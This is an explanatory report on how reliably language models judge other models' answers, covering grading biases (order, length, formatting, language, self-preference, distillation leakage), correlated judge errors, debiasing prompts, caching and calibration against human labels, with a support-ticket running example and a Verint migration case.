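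Participants in the discussion also distinguished confirming one fault from ruling out all faults. Once someone has pointed out a security hole in a program, others can usually confirm it quickly, but confirming that a program has none is much harder. For the same reason, a judge's fails are easier to audit than its passes. If the judge fails a reply for promising a refund, a person can look for the promise in a few seconds. To confirm a pass, that person has to consider everything that might be wrong, and the judge in the running example passed 332 of the candidate's 400 answers.

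In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a broader disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this question. Wentworth guesses that Christiano considers checking an answer easy in general, not just easier than producing one. The argument for judge models depends on something close to this stronger claim, because grading a legal summary could be easier than writing one and still be too hard for the judge.

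### Choosing, verifying and matching

Studies of how well models check answers may measure any of three tasks, illustrated below with the headphones ticket.

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing | The ticket and three possible deadlines, one of them right | Which deadline is right |
| Verifying | The ticket and a reply that gives 16 March | Whether the reply is right |
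| Matching | The ticket, the reply and the correct deadline | Whether the reply gives that deadline |

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, explain how choosing, verifying and producing answers are related. A model that verifies perfectly can also choose perfectly, by checking each option. The reverse isn't true, because a model that is choosing can assume that one option is right. When a question has only one correct answer, a model that can produce it can also verify other answers by comparing them with its own. When there are many correct answers, producing one can be easier than verifying, because the model needs to find only one correct answer but may have to check any answer it is given.

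Models can also pick correct answers without understanding the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to answer MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, from the options alone. It was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A judge comparing two support replies might similarly pick one for features that have little to do with the ticket.

#### Matching against judging

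In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered hard problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions, and a program that compares mathematical expressions determined which answers were right. The researchers then measured how closely other ways of grading agreed with the program. They used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of answers on which two graders agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance.

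| Way of grading | Scott's π |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B chooses among options | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the written answer to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matches the written answer to a reference | 0.98 |

About half of the written answers were right, so a score of 0.72 corresponds to agreement on roughly 86% of them, and 0.98 corresponds to roughly 99%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that was given the correct answer graded better than a model with 671 billion parameters that wasn't.

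Matching also did better on questions answered in ordinary language, taken from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Two of the researchers graded about 800 answers from each set. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged these answers without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

The human graders also worked from the reference answers, so a wrong reference would have led them and the matching models to the same mistake. The researchers kept only questions that both graders thought had one specific correct answer, which removed many from law, psychology and history. The questions they kept are more like one about a returns deadline than a request for help with a faulty kettle.

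#### Verifying against producing

Chandak and colleagues also had Qwen models of several sizes choose, verify and produce answers to MMLU-Pro and MATH questions. The models did much better at choosing than at verifying or producing. They verified about as well as they produced, though the smaller ones were worse at verifying. The researchers conclude that verification can be almost as hard as generation on popular benchmarks, which contradicts the first step of the argument.

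Their scoring made verification look harder than it is for a judge, though. A model got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. A judge that is right about each option 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right on only

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the questions. That happens to be about the share of questions that the largest models answered correctly when they had to write the answer themselves. The result therefore doesn't mean that a judge would misgrade 40% of single replies. The comparison of 0.72 with 0.98 is better evidence about judges, and it shows how much they lose without a reference.

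### Questions that the judge gets wrong

The easiest way to test whether a model can grade work it couldn't do is to have it answer the same questions. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Do Before You Judge*, using 11 judges and 21 tasks with 100 questions each. Three other models, most of them weaker than the judges, wrote the answers to be graded. The researchers split each judge's verdicts by whether the judge had answered the question correctly, and scored them by F1, which falls when a judge rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones.

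On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91% as a judge on questions it had answered correctly itself and 35% on those it had answered incorrectly. The small Gemma 3 4B scored 86% and 55%. All 11 judges scored lower on questions they had answered incorrectly, by 32 to 56 percentage points.

Much of this drop comes from the higher share of wrong answers being graded and has little to do with what the judge knows. Questions that a judge gets wrong are usually hard for other models too, so most of the answers it grades on them are wrong. F1 can then fall sharply even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge always passes 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. Among 100 answers to easy questions, 80 are good, so it passes 72 good answers and 8 bad ones, and its F1 is 90%. Among 100 answers to hard questions, only 10 are good, so it passes 9 good answers and 36 bad ones, and its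 F1 is 33%.

Lin and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Nearly all of the judges were lenient, and on MMLU-Pro the share of answers they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The researchers therefore controlled for whether the graded answer was right when they measured the correlation between a judge's success at answering a question and its success at grading. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5.

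This weak correlation partly supports the second step of the argument, because a judge that can't answer a question may still grade answers to it correctly. But judges also make mistakes on questions they can answer. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% at grading wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves. A company therefore can't assume that the best model on a public ranking will be the best judge.

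Lin and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. This raised the average correlation by about 0.35. On MMLU-Pro it also improved grading, but only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. A judge whose own answer is wrong may mark a correct answer wrong because it differs. Having the judge match answers works better than having it verify them, but the judge can no longer be expected to grade work it couldn't do.

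#### Newer results

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared requests where a large model could improve its own answer unaided with requests where it needed user feedback. The same model then judged pairs of answers from a smaller model, one written with feedback and one without. It chose the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time on the first kind of request and 72.2% on the second. So the model could often pick the better answer even where it couldn't improve its own unaided, but it was wrong more than twice as often on those requests as on the others. The data were synthetic, and the researchers had selected cases in which the answer written with feedback should be better.

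In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most in mathematics and logic. Better solvers tended to be more accurate checkers, but strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, possibly because they had already done so while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. If a candidate has already corrected its obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder for the judge to spot.

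Not every study finds that checking is easier. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites a software-testing study in which models were better at writing the expected results of tests than at recognising correct ones.

### A candidate stronger than its judge

Suppose a customer's headphones keep disconnecting from her laptop. The candidate correctly tells her to turn off a power-saving setting that shuts down the Bluetooth chip. The judge expects advice to reset the headphones, finds nothing about power saving in the help articles, and fails the reply. On another ticket, the candidate names a setting that doesn't exist, but the judge passes the reply because its explanation is so coherent.

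Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found both kinds of error. They had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers without reference answers. Judges accepted fewer of the correct answers to hard problems than to easy ones, perhaps because a judge that gets a problem wrong still trusts its own answer. Judges also caught fewer wrong answers when a stronger model had written them, even though no model was trying to deceive the judge.

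A better judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On very easy or very hard problems, or when a strong model had written the answers, GPT-4o sometimes had no advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B. All of these models are now old, and the problems had objective answers, so a company can't use the study to estimate how large the effect would be with a frontier judge and support tickets.

A weaker judge can do better when it sees how the candidate worked. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed attempts at computer tasks by various agents. It scored the successful attempt higher in 73% to 78% of pairs, depending on how finely it scored, how often it repeated the judgment and how many criteria it used.

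In one pair, the newer Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up a database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed attempt, it created a new database and never compared the two queries' results on the real one. Gemini identified the missing comparison, although it hedged when describing the difference. A judge may be able to detect a skipped check like this even if it couldn't have written the query.

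Gemini had an easier task than a support company's judge that passes or fails single replies. Exactly one attempt in each pair had succeeded, so Gemini only had to choose between them, while the company's judge has to verify each reply on its own. Even with this advantage, 27% of Gemini's comparisons ended in a tie when it used ordinary whole-number scores.

When the candidate may be stronger than the judge, the company can help the judge by writing reference answers for tickets with one correct answer, using code to check dates and amounts, and supplying the candidate's tool calls. It can also have the judge answer each ticket several times. If those answers contradict one another, a person should grade the ticket.

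### How a useful judge can rank two models wrongly

Suppose the judge could write a good reply to only half of the tickets, but it passes most good replies and fails most bad ones. It can then grade work it couldn't do, as the second step of the argument requires. It can still choose the wrong model, because its error rates may differ from one model to another. Here are the current model and two possible candidates, with 400 answers each.

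| | Good answers | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Total passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current model | 300 | 285 of 300 | 35 of 100 | 320 |
| Candidate with more convincing mistakes | 300 | 285 of 300 | 47 of 100 | 332 |
| Candidate with unfamiliar good answers | 340 | 289 of 340 | 21 of 60 | 310 |

The candidate with more convincing mistakes gets 332 passes, as in the running example, and appears to lead the current model by three percentage points, although it is no better. The candidate with unfamiliar good answers gives 40 more good answers than the current model but gets ten fewer passes.

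This judge would count as helpful by the measure that Lu, Teehan and colleagues use. Their *verifier gain* is the share of good answers among those the judge passes, minus the share among all answers. It is 285/320 − 300/400, or about 14 percentage points, for the current model, and about 11 and 8 points for the two candidates. A company could use this judge to filter out bad replies from any of the three models. But filtering only requires the judge to separate good replies from bad ones by the same model, while deciding whether to switch requires it to treat two models alike.

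A judge that makes more mistakes could be better at ranking the two models. If it passed 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them, the current model would get 280 passes and the candidate, with 340 good answers, would get 296, so the better model would rank first.

Zhou and colleagues' results show that unequal error rates occur in practice. They had GPT-4o filter the answers of two Gemma 2 models and measured how many of the remaining answers were correct. Filtering reduced the larger model's lead over the smaller one by 76%, which fits their finding that a weaker model's errors are easier to catch. In a replay, a judge like this would fail more of the weaker model's bad answers, exaggerating the stronger model's lead. Rejecting unfamiliar good answers would have the opposite effect, and the company can't tell from the pass counts which effect is larger. Errors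 that the judge shares with one of the models can also bias the comparison.

To find out, people have to label a sample of answers from both models, including answers that the judge passed. This labeling limits how much of their work the judge can replace.

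## Systematic and random errors of judge models

Suppose the current model answers 320 of the 400 tickets well and the candidate only 312, so the company shouldn't switch. The judge passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. On average, it gives the current model 296 passes and the candidate 290. For this comparison, such mistakes are *random error*, because they don't depend on which model wrote the answer. They shrink the gap between the models but don't reverse it:

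gap in pass rates = (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed) × gap in quality,

which here is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.6 percentage points.

Suppose again that the candidate's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge passes 25% of its bad answers instead of 10%. The candidate then averages 303 passes and looks like the better model. An error that favours one of the two models is *bias*. The table shows how often the candidate would score higher despite being worse.

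| Tickets | Judge with random error only | Judge with bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 30% | 71% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 96% |
| 40,000 | Almost never | Almost always |

These figures treat the verdicts on the two models' answers as independent. In practice, both models tend to fail the same tickets, so chance affects the comparison somewhat less. Still, adding tickets reduces only random error, not bias, so a biased result just looks more certain.

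### Answer order

A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first. If the company always shows the current model's answer first, this preference biases the comparison towards that model. Researchers noticed the problem in GPT-4 in 2023, and recent measurements differ on how much of it remains.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, and it never exceeded 0.04. But the judges could declare a tie, the obvious verdict on identical answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had judges pick winners among different answers. Its estimates imply that, given two equally good answers, GPT-5.1 would pick the first 72% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 about 80%, while DeepSeek-chat would pick the second 92% of the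 time. The Opus figure comes from a single set of 30 answers.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that three recent judges changed their verdict on 13% to 20% of real pairs of chat answers when the order of the answers changed. The company can show the candidate's answer first on a random half of the tickets, so that a judge's preference for one position affects both models equally and becomes random error. Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem.

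### Length and formatting

Good answers are often detailed and neatly laid out, so a judge may reward detail and layout even when they add nothing. To isolate these effects, Soumik paired answers with versions that were about 2.8 times as long but contained no new facts. Soumik also paired answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and bullet points.

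| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

A score of +0.76 means that markdown's share of the verdicts was 76 percentage points higher than plain prose's. Markdown may really be easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

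These judges are now old, and Yin and colleagues tested newer ones on mathematics problems where the wrong solution had professional formatting and the right one was plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right solution 98% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95% and the small Gemma 4 26B 91%. Formatting therefore rarely outweighs a clear mistake, but it could still determine which of two equally correct replies a judge prefers, and two good models will produce many such pairs.

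Invented citations misled the judges more. When a wrong answer to a factual question cited made-up studies and institutions, Opus chose the right answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss 71% and Gemma 51%, though the judges would probably have made some of these mistakes anyway. A candidate that backs up wrong replies with a made-up policy number could pass more often, unless the judge can check the policy.

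### When longer answers are better

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors, and had each model rank all eight answers. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.3 places higher. Longer answers may deserve the higher rank. In the headphones ticket, a reply that explains how to start the return is longer and more useful than one that gives only the deadline.

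Xu and colleagues argue that judges' comparisons can never show how much of a preference for length is bias. A common statistical correction assumes that

apparent quality = real quality + c × length,

and tries to estimate c, the judge's bonus for length. Suppose a long reply appears two points better than a short one. It may really be two points better, or the two may be equally good and the bonus worth two points. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of judgments, where up to 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c. The correction gets its answer from an assumption that length and quality are unrelated.

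Where that assumption is wrong, the correction hides real differences in quality. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better. After correcting for length, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. On a second collection, Nectar, the share fell from 58% to 52%, but the standard there was GPT-4's ranking, which itself favors detail.

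Correction can also help a lot. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs with known winners, and many of the losing answers look good superficially. On one group of these trick pairs, GPT-4o mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better only 13% of the time. A correction fitted to the known winners raised the judge's accuracy from 58% to 86%, but it made almost no difference on ordinary pairs.

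The need for correction also depends on the judge. In tests with answers of known quality, five cheaper judges found 50% to 80% of the best answers without correction and 76% to 100% with it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all of them without correction, but GPT-5.1 was tested on only three sets of answers and Claude Opus 4.8 on only one. A company can check its own judge by writing some replies at two lengths with the same content and comparing the scores.

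### Language

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, translated all 419 LLMBar pairs into Chinese and into mixed Chinese and English. Four judges changed 10.7% to 14.4% of their verdicts compared with the English version. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 79% in English to 73% in Chinese. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, and a few translations may have altered the quality of an answer. Excluding 19 suspicious items made little difference.

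When the judges compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they called a tie 82% to 98% of the time. In the remaining cases they chose the Chinese version more often, so they didn't prefer English itself.

A judge can favour one model if it is less accurate on some tasks than on others. Suppose half the tickets are in English and half in Chinese, and the candidate is four points worse in English and four points better in Chinese, so the models are equal overall. If the judge's errors shrink the measured gap to 80% of its true size in English and 60% in Chinese, the candidate appears 3.2 points worse in English and 2.4 points better in Chinese, or 0.4 points worse overall. The company should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately for each language.

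### Judges that score their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own answers, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. It matters when the judge is also the candidate or comes from the same developer. Ansari and colleagues measured it by taking the average rank that the seven other judges gave each answer and subtracting the rank given by the model that wrote it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that correctly ranks its own good answers highly does not count as biased. The average ranks below are calculated from their published results, with 1 as the best.

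| Model | Rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer. Telling them reduced the effect slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so hiding models' names doesn't solve the problem. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

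Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so any one model might be right about its own work. But the models can't all be right, because the ranks they gave themselves add up to about 27, while the ranks 1 through 8 add up to 36.

A support company is more likely to use pass-or-fail criteria than rankings. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference bias with such criteria too, though on a test of instruction-following it was weaker than in side-by-side comparisons. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. This gap is larger than the candidate's whole lead in the running example. The two Llama 4 judges showed no such preference on HealthBench.

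#### Recognising a better answer

A judge model that prefers its own answer may be right that it is the best one. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them best on average. Researchers therefore look at cases where the judge's own answer is known to be worse, because still picking it suggests favouritism.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it cannot tell the right answer to that question from any wrong one. To account for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If, for example, a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one 40% of the time and the other model's wrong answer 36% of the time, only the four-point difference is self-preference.

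Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance. Some judges still showed self-preference, including Gemma 2 9B, whose self-preference on general instructions fell from 43.5% to 22.9%.

Most of those judges were small and all are now old. Pombal and colleagues ran a similar check on newer models, using programming problems where tests establish whether code works. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. When they grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so confusion over hard questions doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference in recent judges. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time on this task, so these ratios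 describe a small number of mistakes.

### Candidates trained on the judge's answers

Developers often make a cheap model by *distillation*, which means having a stronger model write thousands of answers and training the small one on them. If a company then uses the stronger model as its judge, that judge may favour the small model's familiar style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. For each student, they calculated

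(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers.

If GPT-4o gives its student 62% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50% and the result is 24%, because 62% is 24% higher than 50%. The actual results, averaged over the two students in each pair, were 24% and 28% for GPT-4o against Gemini, 16% and 22% for Llama against Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o against Llama. In the pairs with a large effect, changing the teacher that judges can change which student wins.

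The effect for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 24% to 9% when the judges were models closely related to the teachers, and to 3% when they were models from older series. It also fell to 5% when the teachers had only chosen between pairs of answers instead of writing them. It grew with the share of teacher-written training data, and no amount was clearly safe. The teachers couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking the judge whether it is biased won't help. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the effect in one later test, which suggests that style causes much of it.

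The more recent *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect. The researchers trained two small models on dental-hygiene lessons written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of the five judges met their criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. However, because both small models learned from Claude's lessons, the researchers could only look for changes in scores as the amount of training data grew. No expert had graded the answers.

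The company can avoid the question of whether a judge favors related models by choosing a judge unrelated to either model. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a distillation study, kept the teacher's and student's model families off its panel of judges and checked answers against the source article instead of the teacher's answer. If the teacher supplies both the reference answers and the verdicts, a candidate distilled from it can benefit from both. Most developers don't disclose whose answers they trained their models on, so the company may not know which judges are unrelated.

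### Shared errors and panels of judges

Models can also share factual mistakes. If the judge and the candidate both wrongly assume that a guarantee lasts one year, the judge will pass the candidate's wrong reply and may fail the current model's correct one. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that models may agree because many of them are trained on other models' outputs.

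Shared errors also limit what a company gains by adding judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled about 1,000 items with known answers. On 51 of them all nine were wrong, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.39 = 2.6.

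A panel works best against biases that differ between its members. If GPT-5 gives itself four extra points and two other judges are neutral, averaging the three scores cuts the advantage to 1.3 points. Leaving GPT-5 off the panel removes the advantage. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than variety. Averaging would not remove the preference for markdown that four of Soumik's five judges shared. Asking one judge repeatedly is even less effective. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repetition adds little when the errors are correlated.

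### Prompts meant to reduce bias

Soumik also compared nine methods of reducing bias. On ordinary chat answers, the most successful method had the judge score five criteria and reason step by step, and showed it each pair of answers in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie. Agreement with people rose from 58% to 70% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 64% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

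The same method reduced Llama 3.3's accuracy on LLMBar's trick pairs from 67% to 54%. One answer in each pair is clearly better, so recording a tie when the two verdicts disagree discards the correct verdict. Step-by-step reasoning without the swap was safer and raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

Higher agreement with people didn't always mean less bias. The combined method that improved Claude's agreement by nearly 12 points also raised its preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. A company that adopted this method could see the judge agree with staff more often and still end up favouring whichever model uses more bullet points.

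Yin and colleagues tried two simpler methods. One warns the judge about a particular bias before it decides. The other, *self-debiasing*, has the judge review its verdict for signs of that bias and then decide again. Self-debiasing improved the results in 20 of the 21 pairings of a judge with a bias, across three judges and seven biases. The table gives the share of correct choices for three of the biases.

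| Judge and bias | Ordinary prompt | Warned in advance | Reviewed its verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, invented citations | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formatting | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 26B, invented citations | 51% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 26B, formatting | 91% | 91% | 96% |

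For invented citations, a warning worked better than having Claude review its verdicts. The warning corrected 62 of its 106 mistakes, and reviewing corrected 28. In its reviews, Claude often identified a citation as fake but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

These results may overstate the benefit of a warning in a replay. In the tests for citations, confident wording and formatting, the answer with the feature was always the wrong one, so a judge that marked down any answer with citations would have scored well on the citation test. In real support work, a reply that cites the returns policy is often the better one, and a warning could bias the judge against it. The company should try any new prompt both on tickets where the longer or better-sourced reply is correct and on tickets where it is wrong.

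### Airbnb's cache

A judge can also give the same answer different scores on different runs. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht reports that at Airbnb, scores from the same judge on the same dataset moved by about 1% between runs, while the improvements the team was looking for were only 1% to 3%. The team also had a model generate reference answers, and the text of about three quarters of them changed when the model ran again on identical inputs, though many of these changes may not have affected the meaning.

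The remedy was to store results for each example and reuse them. The system reused a reference answer when the example and the settings that generated it matched, and a score when the example, the model's output, the judge's settings and the measure all matched. More than half of the outputs from different candidates were identical, so the cache saved a lot of work. It also ensured that identical answers got identical scores, and it let a job that failed at example 8,000 resume from there.

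Caching makes a test repeatable, but the stored verdicts can still be wrong. Saberidokht illustrates an unstable example with scores of 0.45, 0.83, 0.52, 0.88 and 0.60 on five runs. A cache keeps whichever score came first. If the current model's answer got 0.45 and an equally good answer from the candidate got 0.88, the candidate would keep that lead in every later report. A cached reference answer with the wrong returns deadline would also lower the score of every correct answer.

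Saberidokht rejects majority voting over repeated runs because it moves towards the judge's typical verdict instead of the correct one. This objection is fair if the judge is biased, but repetition does reduce random error. Saberidokht recommends it for finding unstable examples but notes that it costs too much to use everywhere. The company could score 50 tickets five times each, see how many verdicts change, and cache an average for the kinds of ticket whose verdicts are unstable.

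### Changes to the judge

Caching also can't keep an old judge available. Suppose one version of the judge gave the current model 320 passes, and the next version gave the candidate 332. If the newer version is three percentage points more lenient, that difference accounts for the candidate's whole lead.

Even a minor update can change a judge's rankings as well as its leniency. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a system for selecting proposals moved from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 with the same prompt and threshold. The switch replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Yang and colleagues also found that newer or larger judges aren't reliably better. Among Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion brought a robust gain, and successive versions of MiniMax's M2 brought none.

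*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection, to catch silent changes by providers. It found none, though one provider withdrew a judge before the work was finished. A support company can do the same with a fixed set of replies, but it has to bypass the cache when it rescores them, or the cache will return the old scores and hide any change.

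## Correcting judge scores with a small set of human labels

To correct for its judge's errors, a company can have people grade a sample of the answers, compare their verdicts with the judge's, and use the differences to adjust the score for all 400 tickets. This method, called *calibration*, is only worthwhile if the sample can be small, because a person's verdict costs far more than a judge's.

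### The correction formula

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that passes or fails each answer. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good answers it passes, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad answers it passes. If a share θ of a model's answers is good, then on average

judged pass rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true pass rate = (judged pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

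Suppose the labels show that the judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The current model's judged rate of 80% becomes (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 85.7%, and the candidate's 83% becomes 90%. Both figures rise because most of the answers are good, so the judge wrongly fails more answers than it wrongly passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the model's quality. With this judge, the uncorrected rate is too high for any model whose answers are good less than two thirds of the time and too low for any model above that. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

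The correction widens the candidate's lead from 3 points to 4.3, but it can't change which model is ahead as long as the judge has the same error rates for both. Now suppose the candidate's mistakes are fluent, and the judge passes half of them instead of a fifth. The candidate's true pass rate is then

(0.83 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 82.5%,

which puts it three points behind the current model. A company that had labelled only the current model's answers would have calculated 90% and switched to the worse model. It therefore needs labels on the candidate's answers too, and on those of every later candidate.

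A much smaller difference in the true positive rate can matter just as much. If the judge passes 93% of the candidate's good answers instead of 90%, and still passes 20% of the bad ones, the corrected rate falls from 90% to 86.3%. Good answers far outnumber bad ones, so a small error in the true positive rate affects many more verdicts than an equal error in the false positive rate.

### Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku

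Casey and colleagues used hand-graded answers to correct automatic scores in the Verint migration described earlier. The product, which serves six regions, gives the model a question and source texts. The model has to answer from those texts in a fixed XML format or reply that it doesn't know.

Eleven candidates passed Verint's internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. The team first eliminated OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, because they couldn't reliably produce the XML. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples of correct output to its prompt. The remaining models answered 200 questions from each of two public collections, HotpotQA and SQuAD, and 51 questions about customer-service documents from Verint's own test set.

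#### Grading 146 answers by hand

Three assessors graded 146 answers drawn at random from all the models' output: 66 from HotpotQA, 55 from the internal set and 25 from SQuAD. They worked together and didn't see the automatic scores. Some cases were hard to agree on, such as a reply that left out some of the benefits a person could claim after voluntary redundancy when the question asked which ones they were. The assessors first tried failing such replies only if the omission would cause the user a problem, but this left too many unclear cases, so they decided to fail any reply that omitted an item from a list the user asked for. The human labels also contain errors, as one assessor misread a source and marked a wrong answer as correct.

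The team then compared five automatic measures with the human verdicts. Three came from RAGAS, a public toolkit for testing systems that answer from documents. The other two were the team's own judge prompts, run on Claude 4 Sonnet. One checked the answer for contradictions with a reference answer, and the other checked it against the source texts. The team dropped SQuAD at this point because its sample contained too few wrong answers.

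| Measure | Internal: good answers passed | Internal: bad answers passed | HotpotQA: good answers passed | HotpotQA: bad answers passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check against sources | 91% | 38% | 88% | 10% |
| Check against reference | 86% | 50% | 85% | 30% |
| RAGAS correctness | 76% | 69% | 75% | 20% |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 88% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| RAGAS relevance | 81% | 81% | 67% | 40% |

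On the internal questions, RAGAS relevance passed good and bad answers equally often, so its scores don't indicate whether an answer is correct, and the correction formula would divide by almost zero. On HotpotQA, RAGAS faithfulness passed bad answers more often than good ones. The team chose the check against sources, which was the most accurate on both sets.

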